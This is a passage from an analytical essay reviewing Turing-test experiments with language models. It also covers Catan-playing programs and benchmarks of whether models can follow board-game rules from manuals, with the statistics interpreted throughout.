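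The comparison with the shorter games is better for Llama 3.1, because it had the same persona in both studies and the interrogators came from the same website. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of about 20 points to a rise of about 2, so the extra ten minutes may have helped the interrogators a good deal or not at all, but they didn't make the machine easy to recognise. In the five-minute study, interrogators also did better against Llama 3.1 when games ran longer, but they chose when to stop, so those who took longer may just have been more careful.

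Interrogators who make small talk may not learn much more in fifteen minutes than in five. Extra time should help more when an interrogator has a plan and can return to an earlier answer or test what the witness has learned. Jones and Bergen suggest games of an hour or several hours, expert interrogators, and prizes for correct answers. Without such experiments, passing a fifteen-minute test is weak evidence that a system would pass the two-hour adversarial test that some forecasts use.

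### An experiment in which the machine failed

Jones and Bergen mention two earlier three-player experiments with older language models, in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. In one of them, from 2025, Temtsin, Bartneck, Proudfoot and a fourth researcher tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They complained that the studies claiming a pass hadn't followed Turing's instructions, and set out to follow them closely.

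Temtsin and colleagues ran an experiment in two parts. In one, a man imitated a woman, as in Turing's opening description. In the other, the computer imitated a human, and the interrogator could ask questions with no time limit. This is how Copeland reads Turing's test. Only one participant took GPT-4 Turbo for the human, and they concluded that the model had failed.

The result isn't a fluke of a small sample. If only one person was wrong and more than 90% were right, there must have been at least eleven interrogators. The chance that eleven people who were merely guessing would make no more than one mistake is

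$$\frac{1+11}{2^{11}}=\frac{12}{2048}\approx0.6\%,$$

and with more interrogators it would be lower still. So GPT-4 Turbo clearly failed the standard test. Under Turing's comparative criterion, it could have passed only if the men had been equally hopeless at passing as women. That isn't absurd, given the earlier experiment in which men consistently failed, but a machine that passed in this way would hardly have been impressive.

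One team's machine fooled people in 73% of games, the other's in fewer than 10%. The model and its prompt probably explain most of the gap. Without a persona, GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, fooled only 21% of Jones and Bergen's interrogators and only 17% of the undergraduates. Those rates are not far above 10%. GPT-4 with a persona did reach 54% in the 2024 experiment, but interrogators there questioned only one witness at a time, so they couldn't compare it directly with a person.

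Time limits may explain some of the rest, because interrogators with five minutes sometimes have to guess, while those without a limit can stop when they feel sure. In the fifteen-minute games, however, extra time changed the rate for Llama 3.1 by at most 20 points, far less than the gap between the teams. The choice of interrogators could matter about as much, judging by the difference between undergraduates and Prolific workers. Sample size affects only the precision of the rates. Jones and Bergen's rate is much more precise because it comes from 254 games with GPT-4.5 and the persona, but both results are too far from 50% to be due to chance.

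The two results are therefore compatible, since an older model failed and a newer one with a carefully chosen persona passed. A direct test would give GPT-4 Turbo the persona prompt and five minutes, and GPT-5 an interrogator with no time limit. If GPT-5 then failed, the time limit would matter much more than the fifteen-minute study suggests.

### The Turing Game

Another design has no interrogator. In *The Turing Game*, which opened to the public at the Ars Electronica Festival in September 2024, two people and a chatbot share a chat, and each person tries to find out which of the other two is the machine. The people win only if both are right, so they have a reason to help each other. They can talk for as long as they like.

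According to Lewandowski and colleagues, the people won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss, and the machines won 24%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from other experiments, because the people won only if both of them were right. Two people guessing independently, each with a 50% chance of being right, would both be right 25% of the time. Against a perfect imitation, the people would therefore win about 25% of games and the machine 75%, far more than the machines actually won. If the two players' decisions were independent, a 76% win rate would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, since $0.87^2\approx0.76$. But the decisions weren't independent, because the players shared a conversation and could persuade each other.

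A human player gave up in about a quarter of all games, and some of these players may have been unable to decide. But even if every game the people didn't win counted as a win for the machine, the people would still have won 48%, nearly twice what they would achieve by guessing.

The players were more accurate in longer games, but their accuracy levelled off at about 80% after two or three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages. Players decided when to vote, so the early votes may have come from people who were careless anyway. Still, the pattern agrees reasonably well with the fifteen-minute study, in which more time made no dramatic difference.

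Lewandowski and colleagues also estimated how the bots would do against good players. They rated players by their recent wins and losses, and gave the better ones more influence on a bot's score. With this weighting, the success rate of AllTalker, one of their three bots, fell from 25% to 12%. The weighting is partly circular, because players earned their high ratings by beating the same bots. As a better method, they propose identifying the good players in one set of games and testing the bots against them in another.

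The other evidence on skill is mixed. In the 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about LLMs or had played more games were better at detecting the machine. In the three-player experiments, neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots made a reliable difference, and practice helped the Prolific workers but not the undergraduates. But nobody told these players after a round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Training seems quite likely to help, especially if it teaches people to use the bizarre questions and jailbreaks that worked best.

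The Turing Game is also harder for the machine because the machine has to follow two people talking to each other, and notice whose turn it is and who has begun to suspect whom. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time couldn't take part in a group discussion at a human level. Their results can't show whether newer models could, which would be worth testing because the board-game test also involves several people at one table.

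### Imitating one particular man

People know much better how a friend should sound than how a stranger should, so *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which an impostor has to pass as a specific person whom the interrogator knows. The real person, called the target, chats normally while the impostor imitates them. The players have ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The set problem is meant to prevent questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday?"

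First, ten groups of three acquaintances played without a machine, taking turns in each role. The interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 games, or 57%, which is close to guessing. They mostly judged by word choice, spelling habits and emojis, and by how outgoing or conscientious the player seemed. Knowing someone well didn't reliably help, because a close friend is also a better impostor. In the group with the strongest friendships, the interrogators were wrong every time.

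The researchers then built a machine to imitate the paper's lead author. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a 2,400-word autobiography, his personality test results, and a description of his writing style. They also gave it access to an archive of his private conversations, which contained more than 434,000 messages, 39% of them his own. Before each reply, the software searched the archive for the 50 passages most relevant to the current chat and added them to the prompt. It then waited a little and typed at human speed.

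Twenty of the author's friends played against the machine in pairs, believing that all the players were human. In one round, the machine and one friend both pretended to be the author, and the other friend had to decide which was real. The interrogator chose the machine in 7 of 10 games. In another round, the machine competed with the author himself, and the interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 20 games.

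Wellyanto and colleagues stress that neither result differs significantly from chance. The 95% interval for the result of 7 out of 10 is 40% to 89%, so the machine may have been a much better impostor than his friends or a slightly worse one.

This experiment allows a rough comparison very like Turing's own. Human impostors succeeded in 43% of games against a real target, and the machine succeeded in 35%. The margin of error on the difference is about 27 points, so the interval for the machine's success rate runs from 36 points below the human impostors' rate to 19 points above it. About 180 games in each arm would reduce the margin to 10 points. The games also had different players, the machine had only one target, and the author had to conduct two conversations at once while his imitator had only one in each game.

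The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The machine exaggerated the author's style, using too many emojis, repeating "Yo bruh", and writing "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, when he would normally save it for the end. One friend called him incompetent and became suspicious when he didn't argue back. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The machine received the same messages but didn't respond to them. The prompt's instruction to stay on topic may explain some of this.

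When a researcher asked them directly afterwards, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. These interrogators were looking for a friend who was pretending, not for a machine, so they had less reason to ask the questions that expose machines.

### Which experiments ran the original game

None of these experiments ran the game as Turing first described it, where a machine takes the part of a man pretending to be a woman. The table compares them with both versions of the test.

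| Experiment | The machine imitated | Human impostors to compare it with | Result in the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?* | A person | None | Not a direct test, because players met one partner at a time |
| Jones and Bergen, three players | A person | None | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed with a persona; Llama 3.1 was less consistent |
| Temtsin and colleagues | A person | Men imitating women | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
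| *The Turing Game* | A person | None | All the bots together did far worse than a perfect imitation would |
| Personal Imitation Game | The paper's lead author | Friends imitating a friend | Not a direct test, and too few games |

Jones and Bergen say that most people regard their setup as the standard or original Turing test, and it is certainly the standard one. They acknowledge that in some places Turing has both the man and the machine pretend to be women. They think this would probably be harder for the interrogator, because both witnesses might be lying. On Sterrett's reading, however, the woman answers honestly. Jones and Bergen also had no men pretending to be women for the machine to match, so their 73%, however impressive, can't count as a pass of the original game.

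GPT-4.5's result does suggest that a similar machine would have a good chance in the original game. The machine would again compete with an honest human witness, and a persona prompt could have it play a woman as easily as a young man who likes the internet. It would have to seem female as well as human, since the interrogator would also be looking for signs of a man. But interrogators would naturally ask about personal experience to find the woman, and such questions were among the least effective against LLMs. Men may not set a high standard either. If GPT-4.5's rate halved because of the change of task, it would still fool the interrogator in more than a third of games, which is above the 30% in the earlier worked example of a comparison with men.

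The main reason to doubt this prediction is that the result may depend on who the interrogators are. Few of Jones and Bergen's players tried nonsense or jailbreaks, and those who did were the most accurate. An examiner who recruited interrogators experienced with these tactics could lower the machine's rate without affecting the men's.

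## Programs built to play Catan

Researchers have been writing programs that play Catan since at least 2004, and some play fairly well. For most of that time, programmers read the rules and turned them into code, so the program only had to choose among the legal moves. When such a program wins, we learn something about its judgement in Catan, but not whether it could have learned the game from the manual.

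### Counting the turns to victory

JSettlers is an open-source version of Catan by Robert Thomas, and many online Catan servers run on it. Its computer player does not learn. According to Dobre and Lascarides (2018), in *Exploiting Action Categories in Learning Complex Games*, it uses hand-written formulas to estimate how quickly it can reach ten points. Carleton College's *Evolvers of Catan Technical Documentation* describes the "smart" version, which runs a simplified simulation of each option to predict how many turns it and its opponents would need to win. Suppose it predicts that it will win in 20 turns and the leading opponent in 18. A city might shorten its own wait to 17 turns. A road might shorten it only to 19 but block the leader from a good corner and lengthen the leader's wait to 24, so the road could be the better purchase.

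Experienced players easily beat hand-written programs of this kind. JSettlers still became the standard opponent in Catan research, so most published win rates measure only how much better a program is than a mediocre player.

### Learning from random games

In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Settlers of Catan*, Szita, Chaslot and Spronck tried a method that had recently produced the best Go programs. Before each move, their program simulates thousands of games from the current position and records which moves tend to lead to wins.

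The record is a tree, with the current position at the root and possible later positions on the branches. In each cycle of the search, the program follows promising moves through the tree to its edge, where it adds one new position. From there it plays a quick game to the end, choosing every player's moves at random and rolling simulated dice. It then goes back along the path and updates the number of games and wins at each position. When time runs out, it makes the move with the best results.

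A move that lost its first two random games may still be a good one, so the program can't simply follow the moves that have won most often. In the version that Dobre and Lascarides describe, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{w}{m}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of times it has tried the move, $w$ is the number of wins that followed, $n$ is the number of times it has visited the position, and $C$ sets how adventurous it is. Suppose it has visited a position 100 times. It built a settlement 80 times and won 40 of those games, and it built a road 20 times and won 8. With $C=1$, the settlement scores $0.50+0.34=0.84$ and the road $0.40+0.68=1.08$. The program therefore tries the road next, because its poor record is based on so few games.

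Szita and colleagues ran 100 games against three JSettlers players, so an equally good player would win about 25%. A player that moved at random won none. The tree search won 27% with 1,000 simulated games per move and 49% with 10,000. The 95% interval for the 49% result is about 39% to 59%, which is entirely above 25%, so the program was clearly better than JSettlers at that setting.

The program played a simplified version of Catan, though. Everyone's cards were visible, and the program couldn't trade with other players, although the JSettlers players could still trade among themselves. Szita and colleagues credited each possible settlement with 20 imaginary wins in advance and each city with 10, which made the program considerably stronger. They also tried making the players in the imaginary games build settlements and cities whenever possible, on the theory that building is always good,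 but this made the program weaker.

Szita, who had played about 100 games of Catan, also played a few dozen against the program, and the team concluded that an expert could still beat it confidently. The program built too few settlements. A settlement requires four different resources, which often take three or four rounds to save up, and in the meantime the program tended to spend its brick and lumber on a road for a small immediate advantage.

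Trading between players makes random games much less useful. In a position with 90 possible trades and ten other moves, a random player trades nine times out of ten, and the next player may well trade the cards back. Dobre and Lascarides found that random games lasted an average of 11,639 moves, compared with 152 in games between people. They instead chose a type of move at random, such as trading or building a road, and then a particular move of that type. The resulting program was the first of its kind to handle all the game's legal actions, including trades, and it beat the earlier programs, though it could still see every player's cards. In a later paper, *POMCP with Human Preferences in Settlers of Catan*, Dobre and Lascarides extended a method for planning with hidden information and drew on records of human play.

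### Five weeks of self-play

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program according to the rewards its actions bring. In *Playing Catan with Cross-dimensional Neural Network*, Gendre and Kaneko (2020) used it to train a neural network that initially played at random. The network played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward for each win, plus a small one for each point of its lead. After about five weeks of training, it won 56.5% of 10,000 two-player games against JSettlers, where evenly matched players would each win 50%. The margin of error is one percentage point, so the advantage is small but clear. However, the network was tested with only one opponent per game, and the players couldn't trade with each other.

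Gendre and Kaneko say their program had no prior knowledge of the game, which is true of strategy but not of the rules. They wrote the rules into a fast simulator, and the software blocked illegal moves, so the network never had to learn which moves were legal. They also simplified discarding after a 7 by having the network choose among 70 combinations of four cards to keep, instead of 1,599,979 possible discards.

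In *Deep Catan*, Driss and Cazenave combined a neural network with tree search to play the four-player game with hidden cards and trades only with the bank. They tested the program only against variants of itself. A version with an extra network to evaluate individual moves won 60% of 400 games against one without it, with two copies of each version in every game. This shows that the extra network helped, but not how well either version would do against JSettlers or a person.

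Their paper also lists the resources needed for a city as three ore and one grain, but the manual's rule is three ore and two grain. This may be a misprint. But if the simulator contained the same mistake, the program would have learned to play with cities that needed too little grain. Practice would not have corrected this, because a program that gets its rules from programmers also gets any mistakes they make in reading the manual.

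### What a game without trades leaves out

Two results that Gendre and Kaneko summarise suggest that trading matters more in Catan than Szita and colleagues thought. Szita's team had concluded that leaving out trades made little difference, at least against JSettlers, which trades badly. Other researchers used reinforcement learning to replace only the trading part of the JSettlers player. Against three ordinary JSettlers players, one of these programs won 49% of its games and the other 52%, so better trading alone roughly doubled the win rate. The gain might be smaller against people, who are harder to exploit, but a program that never trades is clearly missing an important part of Catan.

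Recent studies have tested how language models bargain in other games. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, compared 216 people with several leading models. People bargaining with people made about the same total gains as models bargaining with models. But the models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people held out for fair terms and were refused more often. In mixed games, people might learn to take advantage of the models' generosity. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested models over 242 rounds of an auction and bluffing game. Two simple coded players beat most of the models, so fluent language evidently isn't enough to make a good trader.

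### Language models at the board

In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had language models play Catan in the open-source simulator Catanatron against its strongest built-in player, AlphaBeta. AlphaBeta searches two moves ahead, assumes that its opponent will make the best reply, and skips lines of play that can't change its decision. It scores the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. According to project notes that Safety CLI reproduces, the formula includes a player's production and the building sites within reach.

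All the games had two players. In the simplest version, the model received a raw description of the position and a list of available actions, and picked one. Another version explained the position more clearly and added strategic advice written by people. In a third, which Belle and colleagues call PromptEvolver, one copy of the model rewrote a second copy's instructions ten times, with access to the results of earlier games and to web search. The second copy played five games on a small map with each set of instructions, then ten new games on the full map with the best set.

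The table shows the average number of victory points over ten games. Every player starts with two points, and a player that moved at random averaged 2.34.

| Model | Plain prompt | Human advice | Rewritten prompt | Wins with rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral Large | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0 of 10 |

The models lost all 60 games they played with the plain prompt or the human advice. With its rewritten prompt, Claude nearly doubled its score and its games were much closer. It won one of ten, but a sample that small is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

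Luck makes a sample of ten games even less informative in Catan than in most games. *Seeding for Success* (2025) used competent programs to measure how much the board and dice determine the result. The player who moved first won 22% of games overall, but this player's chance of winning ranged from 4% to 56% across the middle 95% of random set-ups. A few favourable boards could easily make one prompt look better than another.

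In Belle and colleagues' most ambitious system, AgentEvolver, the model wrote the code of a Catan player, starting from a blank file. Copies of the model took different roles, such as analysing the last game, researching strategy and writing code. The reported scores are inconsistent. The best players score 2.7 to 2.8 points in the main results, hardly more than random play, but 4.0 to 6.1 in the appendix. The paper also reports improvements of 34% to 40% over the random player, but these percentages match a baseline of 2.00, while the same table lists 2.34. Measured against 2.34, the improvements are 14% to 20%. If the best of ten versions was chosen using the same games that produced its score, even these figures are too high.

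None of this tested learning from the manual. The sample prompt in the paper states that the model is playing Settlers of Catan and needs ten points, explains how to read the board, and numbers each available action, with its cost. Its "Rules" section contains instructions for formatting the answer. The model therefore had to rely on its training for how the robber works or why a long road is valuable, though PromptEvolver could also look up strategy online. The model also didn't have to work out which moves were legal, because Catanatron's *Fast Settlers of Catan Python Implementation* requires every player to return an action from the simulator's list.

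The most relevant result is Claude's improvement from 3.7 points to 7.2. The connections in its network and the game stayed the same, so unless the improvement was luck, a page of text caused it. Claude got most of its points from cities and development cards, and held Largest Army in eight of the ten games. A plan like this is closer to the official website's playing tips than to the manual, but the game test also depends on turning written instructions into better moves.

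The losses to AlphaBeta don't show that the models played worse than a human newcomer, because no newcomers played against AlphaBeta. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer results are mostly anecdotes. Backlist carries one person's report of two full games of Catan between language models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash won both. Even among four equally good models, the winner of the first game would win the second a quarter of the time.

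People have played too few games against Catan programs to establish much about how strong the programs are. *Human-in-the-Loop Agent Development for Catan*, by vsanimator, describes four-player games against agents that followed written guidelines and chose from a list of possible actions. After adding ten drills on where to place the first settlements, the author played five games and won three. That is well above the 25% expected of an equal player, but it could easily be luck over so few games. In a thesis on Catan, Piszczek judges that the bots on the online-play website Colonist are still far from human level, and that Catanatron has made little progress in recent years.

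### What happened with chess

People can easily misread a machine's win at a game. Newell and Good once linked chess closely to general intelligence, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue had special hardware for searching through moves, a formula that human experts had helped to write, and a library of openings prepared with Kasparov in mind, but it couldn't have played draughts. As *Leveling the Playing Field* recounts, one magazine article dismissed Deep Blue's play in the first game as mere calculation, then described the same machine's win in the second as brilliant and creative.

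People tend to infer broad competence from a good performance. We would expect the world's best Go player to cope with a board of a different size and to be at least passable at chess. Most game programs can't do this without further training. Today's language models are much more versatile, but their chess scores still need careful interpretation. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* contrasts the chess engine Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions per second, with language models, which rely on pattern recognition in a way Google thinks "mirrors human play". That may be true, but a model has also read far more about chess than any person has.

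### Can a contest with people be fair?

*Leveling the Playing Field* lists seven ways a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair. The two may receive different information about the game or have different ways of acting in it. They may also differ in practice, in knowledge that others have collected for them, in computing power, in emotions and fatigue, or in common sense. The paper uses this list to argue that no such contest can be completely fair.

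Small changes to how a program observes a game can affect how well it plays. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II beat professional players while it could observe the whole map at once. The developers then made it move the camera as a person does, and it lost the next match. One match proves little, but the program's earlier opponents may have had reason to call their matches unfair.

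Trying to remove every advantage the machine has soon becomes absurd. Deep Blue explored positions in its memory, so perhaps Kasparov should have had spare boards on which to try out moves. The same reasoning would allow him a computer, and eventually the same program as his opponent, so that the program would be playing against itself. Restricting the machine instead, by forbidding anything that is mere calculation, would forbid everything it does.

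A manual-only test with an altered or unpublished game addresses the complaints about practice and collected knowledge reasonably well. Nobody has an opening library for a new game, and the limit on practice games applies to everyone. Differences in what players can see and do matter less in a board game than in a video game, since nobody considered AlphaGo a weaker player for having a person place its stones.

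That limit has a loophole. A capable system could read the manual, write its own simulator, and play a million games against itself. It would have learned the game from the manual, and more impressively than Gendre and Kaneko's network did, because it would have programmed the rules itself. But it would also have had far more practice than the people at the table. Gendre and Kaneko's network trained on nearly two billion moves in five weeks. Even at 400 moves a game, that is almost five million games, or one every evening for 13,000 years. An examiner who wants to compare how efficiently people and machines learn should therefore count simulated games as practice. An examiner who only wants to know whether the system can turn a manual into competent play could allow them, as long as the system writes the simulator without help.

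Computing power, fatigue and common sense would remain unequal. Between people, we usually count a better memory or steadier nerves as part of a player's skill, and it isn't obvious why a machine's advantages should count differently when we are testing what it can do. *Leveling the Playing Field* makes the more serious point that success in any single game can't establish human-level intelligence. The manual-only condition doesn't solve this problem, because a system might cope with one new game that resembles those it knows and fail at the next.

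## Tests of whether models understand a game's rules

A player can show that they understood a manual without finishing a game. An examiner can set up a position and ask which moves are legal, what a particular move would change, or how many points someone has. These questions have definite answers, so the examiner needs no opponents and lucky dice can't affect the result. They test whether the player can turn written rules into correct judgements about positions and moves, which is the first half of what the game test demands.

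### Rules in a formal language

In general game playing, researchers write the rules in logic, so programs don't have to read English. The framework the Stanford Logic Group proposed in 2005 uses the Game Description Language (GDL). As Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) explain in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, GDL describes a position as a list of facts, such as which symbol occupies each cell of a noughts-and-crosses grid. Rules derive further facts from these. For example, if the same symbol occupies all three cells of a column, a rule adds the fact that this symbol fills the column. Other rules derive the legal moves and the position that follows each move.

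In GDL, anything the program can't derive is false, so a draughts piece that nobody has moved disappears from the board unless a rule keeps it there for the next turn. Someone translating Catan into such a language would have to state many things that the manual leaves to common sense, including that settlements stay where they are. A program that played well from the translation would show that it could handle new rules, but not that it could understand the manual, because the translator would already have interpreted it.

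### The Civilization manual

*Learning to win by reading manuals in a Monte-Carlo framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2011) describes an early program that did use an ordinary manual. The program used the official manual for Civilization II, a computer strategy game in which players found cities, develop technologies and fight wars, to play against the game's built-in computer opponent. It won 79% of its games with the manual and 46% without it, according to MIT News' *Computer learns language by playing games*.

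The program started with almost no knowledge of English, although separate software labelled the grammar of each sentence. For every action it considered, it picked the sentence in the manual that seemed most relevant. It then labelled the words in that sentence as describing an action, describing the game state, or giving background. Finally, it used the labelled words and the current position to estimate how good the action was.

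Suppose the program picked a sentence from the manual about using settlers to irrigate land near a city. If simulated games went well after settlers irrigated such land, the program strengthened the link between "irrigate" and that action, and between "city" and positions near a city. Those links then affected how it rated other actions. Nobody told it what any word meant, but 135 of the 256 labels in the game also appeared in the manual, which gave it a few clues.

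The program learned from simulated play as well as from the manual. At each turn, it tried out 500 continuations of 20 steps each on copies of the real game, or a million simulated steps in a game of 100 turns. The game software supplied the possible actions and worked out their consequences, so the program never had to learn a rule by reading. It used the manual mainly for advice, such as to build cities on grassland beside a river, which helped it find good actions sooner. This is like using the playing tips in Catan while a computer enforces the rules.

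The reported win rates were also too high. In 2014, Branavan and colleagues explained in a longer paper with the same title that their version of the game had sometimes crashed, more often when a player was losing, so many losses were not counted. With the bug fixed, the program won 65% of 100 games with the manual, while the best version without it won 32%. The margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the program with the manual was clearly better. The correction widened the gap, since MIT News had given 62% for a sophisticated version without the manual. This would make sense if the crashes had hidden more of the weaker program's losses.

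However, a further test suggests that reading explains only part of the improvement. In games stopped after 100 turns, the program won 54% with the manual, 40% with the manual's words shuffled, and 26% in the best version without a manual. About half of the gain therefore remained when the text was nonsense, perhaps because the program used a larger neural network to process text. The other half is better evidence that the program got something useful from the manual's meaning.

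### Questions about a pictured board

*LudoBench*, a set of 638 questions about five modern board games, comes much closer to testing whether a model can apply a manual's rules. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of game positions and asked questions in three tiers of difficulty. The games are Kingdomino, Carcassonne, Catan, Res Arcana and Pax Renaissance, whose rulebooks range from 4 to 44 pages. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) is a different benchmark that tests decisions in the children's race game Ludo.

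The examples in the table are from Kingdomino, in which players build a kingdom from tiles showing terrain and crowns. The model scores are averages over nine models and all the ways of supplying the rules.

| Tier | Example | Questions | Models | Hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the position | How many crowns are there? | 200 | 63% | 97% |
| Applying the rules | How many points does the kingdom score? | 200 | 36% | 89% |
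| Planning a few moves | Which new tile adds the most points? | 238 | 8% | 82% |

The hobbyists were three students with experience of such games. The researchers trained them for the task and let them consult the rulebook. Their scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the students' answers to help find and settle disputed questions, but this can't explain a gap of more than 70 points in the hardest tier. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from November 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

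Peper and colleagues tested models without the rules, with the rules as text, and with pictures of the rulebook's pages. Every model did better with the text than without the rules, but the largest gains were only about seven percentage points. These average gains understate the value of the rules, because nearly a third of the questions are about seeing the position and don't require them. Page images helped some models and made others worse, even though they contain diagrams that people find useful. Some models copied a worked example from the rulebook that looked like the current position but didn't apply to it.

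To separate finding a rule from applying it, the researchers examined GPT-4o's answers to 30 questions about Pax Renaissance.

| Rule and answer | No rulebook | Text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the rule, answered correctly | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Found the rule, answered wrongly | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Missed the rule, answered correctly | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed the rule, answered wrongly | 21 | 6 | 3 |

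The rulebook raised the number of correct answers from 4 to 16 when given as text and to 15 when given as page images. With the images, GPT-4o found the right rule for 27 of the 30 questions but answered 12 of those 27 wrongly. In many of these 12 cases, it had misread the board.

A question about Catan shows how this happens. The blue player has two lumber, one wool, one grain and two ore, and rolls a 5. The question is how much lumber the player can have by the end of the turn without trading with other players. A settlement beside a forest numbered 5 produces one more lumber. Another settlement is at a harbour where the player can exchange two ore for any one resource card, which gives a fourth lumber. The player also has a development card that provides any two resources, so the answer is six. Gemini 3 Pro answered four. It had the general rules for forests, harbours and the development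 card right, but it put the first settlement beside the wrong forest and treated the harbour as requiring three identical cards.

This makes the scores hard to apply to a game test in which the harness describes the board in words. Such a harness would have given Gemini 3 Pro the positions of the settlements, and the model might then have answered correctly. LudoBench is better evidence about whether a model could play with people at a real table, where it would have to see the board.

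### Simulating a game from formal rules

With GDL, researchers can test rule-following without pictures and use a simulator to check every answer. Świechowski and colleagues gave four LLMs the formal rules of 35 games, including chess, draughts and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. The table shows how often each model's answer was exactly right, with no missing or extra facts.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
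|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 96% | 84% | 81% | 31% |
| List all the legal moves | 84% | 69% | 71% | 14% |
| Give the position after five moves | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final position | 65% | 47% | 35% | 10% |

Exact scoring gives credit only for a perfect list of legal moves. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists overlapped with the correct lists by 78% on average, but only 15% were perfect. A player can find a good legal move without a perfect list, but someone who never notices a certain kind of move will sometimes miss the best one.

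Accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 96% chance of getting each move right, and its errors were independent, it would get five in a row right about 82% of the time, but it did so only 73% of the time. The longer task was also harder because the model had to work out the starting position itself. At a real table, the board shows the result of every move, so a player's mistake in predicting one position needn't affect the next. The decline matters more for planning ahead, when the player has to imagine the later positions.

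Świechowski and colleagues also disguised the games by replacing meaningful names such as "capture". On the five-move task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 73% to 64% with random strings, 58% with placeholders such as "term1", and 52% with unrelated words such as "chair". The researchers call the overall decline mild, but GPT-OSS 120B fell from 39% to 8% or less. Recall of familiar games therefore can't explain most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's success, though GPT-OSS 120B evidently relied heavily on the names. The low scores with unrelated words also suggest that, in an altered version of Catan, giving a familiar word such as "robber" a new meaning might make the test harder than inventing a new word would.

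### Writing the game as a program

A model that can turn a manual into a working program has understood much of the manual. *Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o to program twelve games in Python, six well known and six obscure, from descriptions in ordinary language. The descriptions used new names for the games and pieces, so noughts and crosses became "Peridot", with pieces called A and V.

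Each model programmed every game three times, once from the rules alone, once with instructions for a standard game interface called Boardwalk, and once by adapting its rules-only program to that interface. The researchers found that 39% of the 108 programs were free of errors and 24% were unplayable. Claude did best, with 20 of its 36 programs free of errors and none unplayable. Working from the rules alone, it programmed 9 of the 12 games correctly, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o each programmed 5 correctly.

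Some of the failures came from the interface, since a model could understand the game and still leave out a function the interface required. But most of the recorded errors concerned the game itself, especially which moves were legal and when the game ended. The researchers checked the programs by playing one or more rounds, so they may have missed mistakes that appear only in unusual positions.

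The disguises probably didn't remove all the benefit of earlier knowledge, because a model can recognise chess from its rules even under another name. The obscure games produced about 62% of the errors, but Becker and colleagues didn't measure how complicated the games were, so some of the obscure ones may have been harder to program.

A program written from a manual can also help a system play. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Murphy, 2025), an LLM translates the rules into Python, and a search algorithm uses the program to try out moves. The LLM receives records of sample games as well as the rules, so this doesn't test learning from the manual alone. As with hand-coded versions of Catan, any mistake in the code affects how the system plays.

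### How one misread rule spoils a game

Nine Men's Morris starts with an empty board. The players take turns placing their pieces, and only later try to win by capturing the opponent's. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o repeatedly wrote programs that checked from the start whether the opponent had any pieces on the board. As soon as the first player placed a piece, these programs declared that player the winner because the second player had none.

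The second player hasn't had a turn yet, so they haven't lost any pieces. The models had applied a sensible rule in the wrong phase of the game. The rest of the program, including how pieces move and capture, might be correct, but every game would end before those rules applied. Practising against itself wouldn't help a system that relied on this program, because it would learn that the first player always wins and that every opening move is equally good.

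Other misreadings leave a game playable but change it. In draughts, the programs usually ignored the rule that a player who can capture must do so. This removes a standard tactic, offering a piece to force the opponent into a bad position. In one Kingdomino question, a model counted only the grassland squares next to squares with crowns instead of the whole connected territory, and got 11 points instead of 17. A player who made that mistake throughout a game would keep choosing the wrong tiles.

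Models also overlook conditions that matter only occasionally. In *LUDOBENCH*, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves in 4% of cases overall, but in 43% of cases where the dice would take a piece past the finishing square. In the general game playing study, models sometimes proposed diagonal moves in a game that allows only horizontal and vertical ones. The definition of neighbouring squares was in a separate rule. Catan's almanac similarly explains exceptions that the main rules barely mention.

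Common sense can mislead a model too. The formal description of a game called Farmers left out two rules, with the odd result that a player who acquired one kind of goods lost any other kinds. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it found the omissions. But when it had to follow the description, it silently treated the missing rules as present. People would probably do the same, and they would be right to if the manual had a misprint. In a game deliberately altered to have strange rules, however, the same habit would lead a player to ignore the changes.

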